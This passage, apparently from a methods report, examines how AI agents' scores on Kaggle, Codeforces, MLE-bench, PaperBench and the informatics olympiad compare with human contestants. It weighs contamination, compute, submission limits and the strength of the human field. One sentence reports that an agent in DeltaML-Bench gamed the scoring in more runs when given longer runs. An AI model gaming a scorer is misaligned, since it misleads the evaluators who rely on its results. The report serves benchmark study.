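| MLE-STAR | 37.3% | 7.6% |
| RD-Agent | 35.0% | 6.9% |
| AIDE | 32.5% | 3.1% |

All five agents lost between 28 and 34 points. Contamination of the older contests could explain the drop, but so could several other factors.

The newer contests are harder. Kulibaba and colleagues describe the older ones as mostly straightforward tasks in which contestants could do well without complex models or new ideas. To do well in the newer ones, people built many features, generated synthetic data and used outside datasets. Contestants in 2024 and 2025 were also better equipped, since they had almost the same software as the agents and some may have had AI help.

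Part of the drop comes from invalid entries. KompeteAI produced no valid submission in four of the 11 newer contests and one of the 15 older ones, and each of these counts as zero. Without those contests, it would average 22% on the newer ones and 51% on the older ones. The gap would still be large, although failed runs in the remaining contests may account for some of it.

The newer contests may also be contaminated. Four of the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives January 1, 2025 as the cutoff for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Flash has the same cutoff, it could have trained on solutions to the contests that ended in 2024. This might make the comparison understate the effect of contamination, while the other differences between the two groups might make it overstate the effect.

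A system that can't remember any contest would help separate these explanations. AutoGluon is one such system, because it automatically trains and combines standard machine-learning models without using a language model. Tan and colleagues ran it on 16 past Kaggle contests with tabular data and submitted the results to Kaggle. On average it beat 57.9% of the teams, while AIDE with the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash beat 57.6%. Newer methods alone can therefore place a system above the median in an old tabular contest.

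The averages hide some large differences. In a contest on bike rentals, AIDE beat 92% of teams and AutoGluon only 9%. Memory of this famous contest may have helped AIDE, but having the same training data was not enough, since a single agent with the same language model as AIDE in a different scaffold beat only 11%.

Someone could run AutoGluon on both the old and new tabular contests in Kompete-bench. If AutoGluon also scored about 30 points lower on the new ones, harder contests and stronger rivals would be enough to explain the agents' decline. If its score fell much less, contamination would become a more likely explanation.

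### Programming problems before and after a cutoff

Programming problems allow larger comparisons because contest sites keep publishing new ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) examined GPT-4's success on Codeforces problems from before and after its training cutoff of September 2021. Among the older problems, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, where programmers share code. The researchers found no significant link for the newer problems.

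This is more convincing than a fall in the success rate alone. If newer problems were just harder, GPT-4 would solve fewer of them, but there would be no obvious reason for the link with GitHub to disappear. But newer problems have had less time to spread on GitHub, so a link would be harder to detect. The stated cutoff also may not be exact. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they also tested, may have had more exposure than GPT-4 to problems from after the cutoff.

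Other studies report how much success rates fell. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) sorted problems from several contest sites by release date. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) did the same for tasks that GPT-4o had to solve in four programming languages.

| Model and problems | Earlier problems solved | Later problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 33B base model, LeetCode, May and September 2023 | about 60% | about 0% |
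| Codestral, before and since February 2024 | 36.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, in Java, before and after its cutoff | 52.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o, in Scala, before and after its cutoff | 35.8% | 21.6% |

The drops range from 8 points to about 60, but they don't apply directly to Codeforces. *LiveCodeBench* found them mainly on LeetCode, a site where many people practise for job interviews, while performance on the other sites was fairly steady. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) cites LiveCodeBench as evidence of inflated scores on both LeetCode and Codeforces, which goes further than this result supports. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues left LeetCode out of LiveCodeBench Pro because its problems are easier and especially prone to contamination.

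GPT-4o's success rates in OCaml and Haskell, two less common languages, stayed low throughout. The researchers think this is because the model had seen little code in either language. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that the later tasks were simply harder, since harder tasks should have lowered the rates in every language. But these rates were already low, so they had little room to fall.

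Differences in difficulty can confuse comparisons between a model's results on math contest problems from before and after its training cutoff. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its cutoff. All the models in the study did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but for some other contests the pattern was mixed or reversed. Contamination can't make a model do worse on problems it has seen, so differences in difficulty must explain at least some of these results.

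Some developers address this by reporting results only on new problems. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA used problems released after the model's training data ended in August 2024. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues collect each problem while the contest is still running, before any solutions or editorials are online. They criticise CodeElo for relying on an archive of old problems, which makes it hard to tell whether a model worked out a solution or recalled it.

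Collecting a problem soon after it appears protects a test only until developers train the next models. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) lists GPT-5.5's cutoff as December 1, 2025. All 14 Codeforces rounds that DeepSeek used to rate V4-Pro took place before that date, and at least one TML-bench contest opened before it. These tests therefore aren't clean for GPT-5.5, though they may have been for the models first tested on them.

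However, a model that has seen a problem won't necessarily solve it. The same study gave GPT-5.5 three old tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose solutions had been online before its cutoff. With a single try at each, it scored below the average contestant on two of them. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* acknowledges that its test problems are older than its models' cutoffs and that it measured retrieval and reasoning combined. The models' failures are its most useful results, because contamination can't explain a failure, whereas a success could come from either memory or skill.

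### PaperBench's blacklist

The obvious shortcut in PaperBench is to copy the original authors' code, so Starace and colleagues give each paper a blacklist of websites that covers this code and any other replications online. A program searches the agent's logs for blacklisted addresses, and a person reviews whatever it finds. The researchers disqualified 10 of 646 runs (1.5%) for using these sources. The same blacklist applied to the human participants.

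The low number suggests that agents rarely looked up the code, or at least rarely did so at a listed address. The program can't detect a copy at an unlisted address, or code that the model memorized in training. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for memorized code to affect the models of early 2025, but that it might become a problem later.

A model with GPT-5.5's training cutoff could have seen the code published with PaperBench's papers. GPT-5.5's score of 29.5% doesn't look like the result of widespread recall, though a stricter judge may have lowered it. Remembering the published code wouldn't earn full marks anyway, since that code is often incomplete and lacks the script that PaperBench requires.

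Replacing the 20 papers with newer ones would be slow, because each marking scheme took several weeks to write. But OpenAI keeps some additional papers for internal use. If it published a model's scores on both sets, a much better result on the public papers would suggest that the model had learned from published solutions. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for FACTS Grounding, a benchmark whose developers publish half of the test and keep the other half private.

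### When learning from past solutions is fair

Sculley and colleagues take the strictest position on contamination. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares its data online or sends it to a model over the internet. They argue that modern AI should be judged by its performance on tasks entirely new to the system, which no fixed, published benchmark can measure reliably. MLE-bench, past Codeforces rounds and PaperBench would count as leaked under this rule.

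They wrote the paper at Kaggle and recommend contests like Kaggle's as the best alternative, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The rule is still a sensible precaution, because outsiders can rarely check what a model has trained on. But it treats every exposed test alike, whether contamination adds one point to the score or thirty, and evidence from programming problems suggests the effect varies about that much.

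One could also reply that human experts improve by learning from past solutions. A Kaggle contestant who has read a hundred winners' write-ups has an advantage over a beginner, and nobody considers that cheating. Programmers prepare in a similar way. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues describe "knowledge-heavy" problems that become much easier for anyone who has the right code templates. They attribute models' strong performance on these problems to templates that appear word for word in the training data.

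This reply works when the published solutions are for other problems. A model that has learned from old contests how to combine several predictors can use that skill in a new one, just as a person can. The reply also works when the question is whether a system can do a familiar kind of job today. A company that needs a model to sort medical images doesn't care whether the method came from an old Kaggle post, as long as it works on the company's images.

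Comparing a model with the people who entered a contest is unfair if the model has seen solutions to that contest. The human teams had to discover what the winners' posts later explained, so an agent that "would have won a medal" had information its rivals lacked. Its result is also a poor guide to how well it will do on an open research question, since nobody has published the answer. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that most models' ratings fell below 1500 on problems that depend on a fresh insight, well under their ratings on knowledge-heavy problems.

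Contest organisers can let entrants learn from earlier contests without letting them see the answers to the current one. Sculley and colleagues cite the CAFA 5 contest, in which 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published findings. An AI system that enters such a contest live can draw on everything written about earlier ones, as its human competitors can, but neither can have seen the answers.

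## Unequal time, computing power, attempts and tools

Even a model that had never met a contest's solutions would compete under different conditions from the people on the leaderboard. For an MLE-bench agent on the default settings, the main differences are these:

| Condition | MLE-bench agent | Kaggle team | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 hours | weeks or months | people |
| Working pace | non-stop | whatever the members can spare | agent |
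| Hardware | one A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory | its own machines, or a free P100 with 16 GB | depends on the team |
| Score feedback | none, only a check that the file is valid | often five scored entries a day | people |
| Attempts | one graded file per run, averaged over runs | one final result | neither, unless the evaluator keeps the best run |
| Methods and pretrained models | those of the agent's day | those of the contest's day | agent |

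A contestant who submits five entries a day in a 90-day contest gets 450 scores from Kaggle. An agent can hold back part of its training data and score itself on that, as careful contestants also do, but it can't check its estimate against Kaggle's scores.

OpenAI only recommends the agent's settings and asks developers to report any departure from them. The public results include runs of 12, 24 and 36 hours. The agent PiEvolve appears twice, with a medal rate of 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.3% after 24. Another agent reached 61.3% in 12 hours, so agents with the same score can differ twofold in running time.

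### More time and more hardware

In 2024, extra resources improved agents' results only slightly. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, in the AIDE scaffold, 100 hours per contest instead of 24, and its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours. Its medal count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a better candidate solution with a worse one.

Hardware mattered even less. GPT-4o's medal rate was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margins of error. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

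Agents in 2026 make much better use of extra resources. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested an agent that works on several GPUs at once, improving and combining the best programs it has found so far. They ran it for up to 72 hours on 30 MLE-bench contests, using H200 GPUs, which have almost six times the memory of an A10. These are its medal rates:

| Model and hardware | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
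|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 1 GPU | 22.2% | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 4 GPUs | 37.8% | 55.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 8 GPUs | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8 GPUs | 54.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |

Going from one GPU to four added about 15 points at 24 hours, while going from four to eight added almost nothing. The newer model added roughly as many points as the three extra GPUs. The standard errors are around five points.

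The largest of these runs used 576 GPU-hours per contest, 24 times the default, on far better hardware. Many Kaggle teams surely had less computing power. The 76.7% score can't be excused, as agents' scores usually are, by a limit of one day and a single modest GPU.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average share of leaderboard entries that the Gemini 3.0 agent beat. With N GPUs and t hours, the percentile is

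P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With logarithms to base 10, this gives 57 for one GPU and 24 hours, close to the measured 56.8. A second day would raise the figure to 61, and a second GPU to 64. Extended to 90 days, the formula gives 74 for one GPU. By this estimate, the 24-hour limit lowers the agent's result by about 16 percentile points compared with a three-month contest. That is a long extrapolation from three days of data, and the formula assumes that unlimited time leads to a perfect result, so the true difference could well be smaller.

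Extra time also doesn't help an agent that can't tell its good programs from its bad ones. In AIRA2, a separate program scores each candidate on a fixed part of the training data whose labels the agent never sees. This gives the agent something like Kaggle's public leaderboard without using the test data. When the agent scored itself instead, its percentile was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With separate scoring, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. The lack of score feedback may therefore have handicapped earlier agents more than the time limit did.

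Other agents level off sooner. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four agents on the same hardware and found that most of the improvement came in the first five to ten hours, with occasional jumps afterwards. They also found that the amount of time an agent expects to have affects its results from the start. Results from 24 hours into a 100-hour run are therefore not a fair substitute for those from a 24-hour run.

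Longer runs can waste time, and they can also lead agents to game the scoring more often. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on research code, compared longer runs with more restarts, using the same total computing power. For GPT-5 in one scaffold, longer runs made each attempt more reliable, while more restarts let it solve a wider range of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4 in another scaffold, the share of runs that gamed the scoring rose from 33.3% to 47.9% with longer runs.

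### Eight attempts against one team

Repeated attempts helped 2024 agents more than extra time did. o1-preview's medal rate doubled from 16.9% with one attempt per contest to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to match o1-preview's single-attempt rate.

Chan and colleagues measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. If an agent makes n attempts at a contest and c of them win medals, then

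pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts include no medal. The researchers average the result over all the contests. If an agent wins two medals in 16 attempts, its pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%, and its pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%.

The 34.1% comes from grading all eight of o1-preview's files for each contest on the secret test and keeping the best. A Kaggle team has to choose its final entries before anyone sees the private leaderboard, so the figure doesn't show that o1-preview would have won medals in a third of the contests if it had entered them with eight times the effort.

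The fair human comparison for a model's eight attempts is eight teams. Since at least 10% of the teams in any contest earn a medal, eight teams drawn at random from a large field would include a medallist at least 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). o1-preview's 34.1% with eight attempts is poor by that standard.

The agent's attempts also resemble one another more than eight human teams' attempts would. If o1-preview had had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every contest, eight independent attempts would have earned at least one medal in about 77% of contests. The actual figure is less than half that, because the agent kept earning medals in the same contests and failing in the others.

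An agent could instead make many attempts and choose one of them itself, which would be a fair comparison with a team. Brilliantov and colleagues measured how much is lost that way. They combined independent attempts with a total running time of 24 hours on 29 contests, and compared the result with one continuous 24-hour session:

| Method | Agent's own choice | Best file according to the secret test |
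|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 |

The figures are average percentiles on the human leaderboard. The two methods do equally well if the evaluator picks the best file, but the continuous session scores five points higher if the agent has to pick. The researchers suspect that independent attempts lose more when the agent picks because it tests each one on a different part of the training data, so the scores are hard to compare.

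Headline figures can also include extra attempts that are easy to miss. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its agent won medals in 35 of the 75 contests within four hours and in 54 by the end. A contest counts if any of three runs won a medal, so these figures are higher than the single-run rate, which the paper reports separately. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent called HASTE won medals in 77.3% of the low-complexity contests over a campaign of several phases, carrying skills from earlier work into later runs. It won medals in 40.9% in a single pass without those skills. The paper compares the higher figure with other agents' results and cites a 12-hour budget, which probably doesn't cover the whole campaign.

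Taking the best result from several runs is reasonable when the task supplies the true score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied such tasks, including speeding up GPU programs, where the agent can run an official scorer at any time. In their example, five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The average is 5.4, but the better of two runs chosen at random averages 7.1.

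On one machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, and two separate six-hour runs did better than one 12-hour run. A person could also start again and keep the better result, but would need another six hours of work. For a fair comparison, an evaluator would have to give people the same scorer and count all the time they spent.

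### Submission limits at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, shows how much a submission limit can matter. In 2024, OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi under the same rules as human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the system scored 213 of 600 points, placing it at the 49th percentile.

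The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit. To choose them, it grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs it made up, then ranked the groups partly with a learned scoring function. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 points on average, so the selection method added 57 points.

OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the human limit. The same system's score rose from that of an average contestant to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The higher limit allowed the official judge to be used to select among the system's solutions, much as the secret test is used in pass@k.

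Even under the human submission limit, the system had more resources than a student, who can't write 10,000 programs for a problem in an afternoon and then choose among them. But because of the limit, the system had to identify its own good solutions, which is part of the skill the contest tests.

In a test held after the contest, OpenAI's o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions, chosen from about 1,000 programs per problem. In 2025, an OpenAI system kept to the human limits on time and submissions and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. So o1-ioi's result under the relaxed limit of 2024 was an early indication of what later systems could do under the normal limit, but little evidence of how o1-ioi compared with people at the time.

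### How the ranking can depend on the time limit

A leaderboard records the human teams' final standings, so MLE-bench's saved leaderboards can't show where those teams stood after 24 hours, when the agent had to stop. To compare people and agents at several time limits, evaluators need to record the human work as it happens.

RE-Bench, a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended research engineering tasks, such as making a GPU program faster. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts at these tasks from 61 human experts. On each task, the starting solution that everyone receives scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. About 82% of the human attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat the reference.

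The ranking of people and agents reversed as the time increased. With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. An evaluator who tested only one time limit could therefore have reported a large lead for either side, depending on the limit chosen.

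The 32-hour result is the best of separate attempts, so it doesn't show what one expert would achieve in four days on the same task. Someone who kept working on a single solution might do better, or might get stuck on a bad idea that someone starting fresh would have avoided.

These results are for models from 2024. PaperBench found a similar pattern with o1, which the recruited PhDs overtook after 24 hours. The 72-hour AIRA2 runs indicate that current agents improve for longer, so people might need much more time to overtake them, or might not overtake them at all. AIRA2 can't settle this because it had no human scores for the same time limits.

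### Tools the contestants didn't have

An agent that enters a 2013 contest today can use more than a decade of later research. One MLE-bench contest from that year involves writing a program that recognises whale calls. The contestants mostly had to design their own features or train a model from scratch, whereas an agent can download a network already trained on a huge collection of recordings and adapt it in an afternoon. It can also use newer software and faster processors. The agent may therefore beat most of the contestants without being a better engineer than they were.

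Brilliantov and colleagues found that letting agents search a public library of pretrained models made little difference. The average percentile in six-hour attempts rose by about two points with one language model and by less than half a point with another. The agents presumably knew many of the pretrained models already, so these gains don't measure the full value of having such models.

An evaluator could estimate the advantage from the contests' dates. One way is to fit a logistic regression, a formula for how the chance p of winning a medal changes with other quantities:

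ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx + cz

Here x is the number of years from the contest's deadline to the release of the agent's model, and z is the contest's complexity. Suppose the fit gives a = −1.5 and b = 0.25 for low-complexity contests, where z is 0. The agent would then have a 73% chance of a medal in a ten-year-old contest and an 18% chance in one that has just ended. The 18% figure better indicates how the agent would do against people with the same tools.

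But older contests are often easier and more exposed to contamination. The regression can't separate these effects, so b would overestimate the value of newer tools. The estimate for a new contest is also an extrapolation, since even the newest MLE-bench contest is more than two years old.

A more direct correction would be to run the same standard modern software, without a language model, on every contest and credit the agent only with its improvement over that software's result. For tabular data, the evaluator could use AutoGluon. It did about as well as AIDE in Tan and colleagues' test, so AIDE would have little or no average advantage after the correction. For images or sound, the software could adapt a standard pretrained network with the same settings each time.

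Evaluators could also restrict the agent to software and models from before the contest's deadline. That would block newer downloads but not later ideas the model learned in training, such as which network designs turned out to work. Old software is often hard to install on current machines, so an agent might fail for that reason alone.

### Matching time, labour or money

Even if both sides had the same tools, an evaluator would have to decide what an equal budget means. Clock time is the easiest to match, and it is the right measure for someone who wants to know how soon a result will be ready. But it doesn't account for how many people or processors are working. In AIRA2, medal rates were similar for eight GPUs running for three hours (38.9%) and one GPU running for 24 hours (41.1%). Both setups used 24 GPU-hours, but the first took an eighth of the clock time.

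Labour hours are a better measure of human effort. Evaluators can record them for recruited participants, as Starace and colleagues did with timesheets. Agents have no obvious equivalent. Running time is one candidate, but it leaves out the months that developers may have spent adjusting the scaffold to similar contests, which is help a human contestant doesn't get.

An evaluator can add up labour, hardware and model fees by expressing them all in money. This works well for comparing two AI systems because both bills are known. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared teams of agents using a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, with single agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, they could run eight teams of ten small agents. On a task that involves turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, the best of the eight teams scored 52.0 and the best of the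 five agents scored 47.9. At equal cost, the small model's teams won on four of eight tasks.

Matching agents and people by cost would give agents a very different budget from MLE-bench's 24 hours. Brilliantov and colleagues put the price of a day on an A100 GPU at $24 to $85, and the language model in their agent cost about $12 per run. A 24-hour run would therefore cost about $36 to $97, less than one hour of an expert's time at the $100 rate that Starace and colleagues assumed. At that rate, 100 hours of work by a Kaggle team would cost $10,000, which would pay for about 100 to 280 agent runs. The agent would then need a way to choose among those runs without seeing the test labels.

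The 100 hours are an assumption, because Kaggle doesn't record how long contestants work. The contest's dates show the most time a team could have had, but some teams join in the last week. Evaluators therefore can't calculate labour costs, and most teams' hardware spending is also unknown. The prize money can't be used to estimate these costs, because only the winners received any and the amount didn't depend on how much work the other teams did.

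## Who the human competitors were and how hard they tried

Kaggle records submissions in its public archive, Meta Kaggle, but doesn't record working hours. Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, counts 18.7 million submissions from 9.3 million teams between 2010 and July 2026, or about two per team. Only 460 of the archive's 11,930 contests could award medals, and many of the rest are probably exercises in which one entry is enough, so teams in major contests must average more than two. Even in major contests, a leaderboard mixes people who worked for months with people who uploaded only the sample file or someone else's notebook.

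### Serious teams and token entries

Effort is clearer in one contest outside Kaggle, where 299 teams had to work out which laboratory had engineered a piece of DNA. According to *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (2021), the top tenth of teams made 49.1 submissions on average, the other nine tenths made 8.8, and the bottom tenth made 1.4. Teams with more submissions were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.82). Effort surely explains part of this correlation, but teams that are doing well also have more reason to continue.

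Persistent contestants can be hard to find. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, searched MLE-bench contests for people who had made at least eight submissions spread over at least 60% of the contest. They found between five and 12 in each of seven contests. The true numbers are certainly larger, because they relied on public notebooks and missed everyone who kept their code private. Each of the ten contests in their study also had between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks with a valid score, and anyone could have submitted a copy of one that appeared before the deadline.

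People stayed much more engaged in some contests. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020) reports that most teams stayed engaged throughout the MLE-bench contest on magnetic interactions between atoms. The evidence is the time between each team's first and last submissions, so a team with only two entries a month apart would also look engaged.

Contestants' experience varies too. Kaggle gives the title of Expert for two medals, Master for a gold and two silvers, and Grandmaster for five golds, one of them won alone. Yao examined 444,698 participations in medal contests from 2018 to 2025, counting each team member separately. About one in six were by people who already had a title.

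Even contestants with titles often finish well down the leaderboard. In contests since 2023, the 10% of entrants with the highest titles beat about 69% of the field on average, and only 32% of them finished in the top 10%. They may not have tried equally hard in every contest, or their skills may not carry over well from one problem to the next.

### How token entries change a percentile

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 teams in a contest made only a token entry and finished below everyone else. An agent at the 50th percentile beats 500 teams, but 400 of those hardly tried. It beats only 100 of the 600 serious teams, which puts it at the 17th percentile among them. If f is the share of token entries and q is the share of the whole leaderboard that the agent beats, the share of serious teams it beats is

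q′ = (q − f) / (1 − f)

For this contest, the formula gives:

| Teams ahead of the agent | Percentile on the whole leaderboard | Percentile among serious teams |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 17 |
| 250 | 75 | 58 |
| 100 | 90 | 83 |
| 12 | 98.8 | 98.0 |

Token entries make a large difference in the middle of the leaderboard and almost none near the top, so they can inflate the above-median rate. OpenAI's o1-preview beat the median team in 29.4% of its MLE-bench attempts. On a leaderboard like this one, where 40% of the entries are token entries, it could have done so by beating only a sixth of the teams that tried. The 40% share is invented, though, and the real share must differ a lot between contests.

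Medal thresholds are less affected by token entries, but these can still lower them in large fields. Under Kaggle's rules, a contest with 1,000 teams has 100 medals, and it would still have 100 if only the 600 serious teams had entered. A contest with 3,000 teams has 300 medals. If 1,200 of those teams made token entries, the 1,800 serious teams alone would have had 180.

Copied notebooks cause a different problem, because a good one can leave many teams tied in the middle of the leaderboard or higher. If 200 of 1,000 teams submit the same notebook and tie for places 301 to 500, an agent slightly worse than the notebook beats about 50% of the field and an agent slightly better beats about 70%. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) includes a chart of all final scores in a European Space Agency contest, with the scores of the public notebooks and a trivial baseline marked in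 colour. The same chart for each MLE-bench contest would show whether an agent had beaten people's own work or only a popular notebook.

Evaluators could also use Meta Kaggle to leave out teams that scored no better than the sample file or made fewer than, say, five submissions. A minimum number of submissions would exclude some capable teams that needed only one or two, so reporting the percentile with and without the filter would be best. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) also provides information about experience, grouping the participants in one Kaggle contest by title and by number of previous contests.

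Leaderboards put the agent at a disadvantage because they omit people who try a contest but never produce a valid file, whereas MLE-bench counts an agent's invalid files as failures. Some of those people would have finished near the bottom, so omitting them makes the human field look stronger than the group that started.

### Luck near the top

When many teams have similar programs, chance helps decide which one wins, and the winner of a larger field tends to have had more luck. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If 100 equally good programs had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, not counting variation shared by all teams (such as from an easy test set), the winner's score would therefore overstate its program's quality by an average of 0.5 points. With ten teams, the average overstatement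 would be about 0.3 points.

This makes the top thresholds harder for an agent to reach. In a contest with 100 teams, gold goes to the top ten. If all 100 teams were equally good, an agent exactly as good as them would reach the gold threshold in only about 10% of attempts.

Real contests have close finishes too. In the European Space Agency contest, the differences between the teams in sixth to twelfth place were not statistically significant, even though the private test had 6,750 data points. A gold cutoff at tenth place would separate teams that might well have finished in a different order on another test.

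### Who stays away

Many people register on Kaggle without competing, so "better than 99% of Kaggle users" would be a much weaker claim than "better than 99% of contestants". On one day in March 2025, 30,701 people opened accounts, a surge that *Kaggle Chronicles* links to a Google course on generative AI. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports over 23 million registered users and just over 350 Grandmasters, or about one in 66,000. The medal contests Yao studied had only 197,561 different participants, and 350 Grandmasters would be about one in 560 of them.

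Most professional researchers never enter, and it is hard to say how much stronger the leaderboards would be if they did. In the DNA contest, a quarter of the teams had higher top-10 accuracy (the share of cases with the right laboratory among a model's ten best guesses) than any earlier machine-learning model, and the winning team beat the best earlier model by more than ten percentage points. So a contest can attract people who outperform published research, at least on a problem that few researchers have studied. But three quarters of the teams did not beat the best earlier model, so an agent that beat the median team might still have been well behind that model.

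Prize money also affects who enters. A team from NVIDIA won $262,144 for first place in a contest on mathematical reasoning, about ten times the average total prize money of an MLE-bench contest. The atomic-interactions contest's organisers estimated turnout from how it had varied with prize money in earlier contests. Skilled people have limited time, so a large prize probably draws some of them away from contests with smaller prizes. A saved leaderboard doesn't show which strong contestants stayed out because they were busy with something else.

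Competitors who do well are also much more likely to return. Of the people in Yao's data who had no medals before late 2022, 7.8% entered another medal contest from 2023 to 2025, compared with 56.6% of those with six or more medals. Each leaderboard therefore combines a fairly stable group of regulars with many people who may never compete again.

A few contestants cheat. Vice's *Kaggle data science community rocked by pet adoption contest cheating scandal* describes a team that hid scraped answers in its program and would otherwise have finished around 100th. One such team hardly changes an agent's percentile, but it can take a gold-medal place and slightly raise the score needed for gold.

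### Adjusting for the strength of opponents

Token entries matter less for Codeforces ratings, because the formula accounts for opponents' ratings. A contestant rated 350 has about a 0.1% chance of finishing ahead of a model rated 1500, so adding hundreds of such contestants to a round would barely change the model's rating, though it would raise the model's percentile among users.

In Quan and colleagues' list of all Codeforces users, the lowest 13% have ratings of 415 or less, and many of them have probably entered only one round. Without that 13%, a rating of 1073 would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd, a smaller change than in the Kaggle example.

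*Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) tested its system, Agent K, on 81 past Kaggle contests and rated it with Elo-MMR, a version of Elo for contests with many entrants. Elo-MMR treats each contest as a set of head-to-head matches, so beating strong opponents counts for more than beating weak ones.

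The first version of the Agent K paper compared the agent with 5,856 Kaggle users and claimed in its title that it had reached "Kaggle Grandmaster Level". The revised version uses 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same contests, which excludes most casual users. Agent K's rating was 1694, higher than about 82% of the group and slightly above the median for Masters. Grosnit and colleagues now describe its performance as human-level and compare it with Masters instead of Grandmasters.

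Kaggle's rules don't support the Grandmaster claim either. Agent K's scores would have earned nine golds, eight silvers and 12 bronzes, but only four of the golds and four of the silvers were in contests that awarded medals. Those eight medals would be enough for the title of Master but one gold short of Grandmaster. The other 21, including all the bronzes, come from applying the same thresholds to contests without medals, as Chan and colleagues also do in MLE-bench. One of those contests, on predicting house prices, was for a machine-learning course and had 6,999 participants. If each was a separate team, about 700 of them would have reached the bronze threshold.

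The comparison with Masters also has weaknesses. Grosnit and colleagues used the titles people held when the paper was written, which could be years after the contests, so someone listed as a Master may have been a beginner when they competed. Titles are also a poor guide to current form, since Yao found that a medal loses nearly all its power to predict later results after the first year.

The Elo-MMR rating system can't measure effort. If a Grandmaster spends 20 minutes on a practice contest and finishes in the middle, the system treats this as a normal performance. An agent that tries equally hard in every contest then gains rating points from opponents who weren't trying hard. Evaluators could reduce this problem by calculating separate ratings for medal contests and practice contests, where people have less reason to work hard.

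The choice of contests also affects the paper's evidence on contamination. Grosnit and colleagues point to two contests that ended after the training cutoff of Agent K's most recent language model. The agent beat more than 88% of participants in them, but both were playground contests, which Kaggle runs mainly for practice. In Kulibaba and colleagues' test on newer contests, five other agents beat only 3% to 14% of entrants on average. The agents and contests differ, but a high rank in a playground contest is weak evidence of how an agent would do in a contest with medals and large prizes.

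Agent K also had newer tools than many of its opponents. When Grosnit and colleagues excluded entries that used models released after their contest's deadline, 19 of its 29 medals remained, which suggests that newer pretrained models accounted for a substantial minority of the medals.

### Human contestants with AI assistants

Human competitors in recent contests also have AI tools. In March 2026, Chris Deotte won a Kaggle playground contest on predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026), by Deotte, reports that three language models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting predictive models.

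Deotte guided the language models through techniques that Kaggle Grandmasters use, so the win shows what an expert can do with AI assistants, not what the assistants could do alone. The leaderboard lists it as a human entry.

Kaggle doesn't prohibit AI assistance, and its archive doesn't show who used it. Yao tried to measure an AI-like style of working, in which a contestant makes few submissions but starts with a strong one. Contestants' habits didn't change noticeably more after ChatGPT's release than they had before it. Evaluators therefore have no reliable way to remove AI-assisted entries from a leaderboard, although they can remove token ones.

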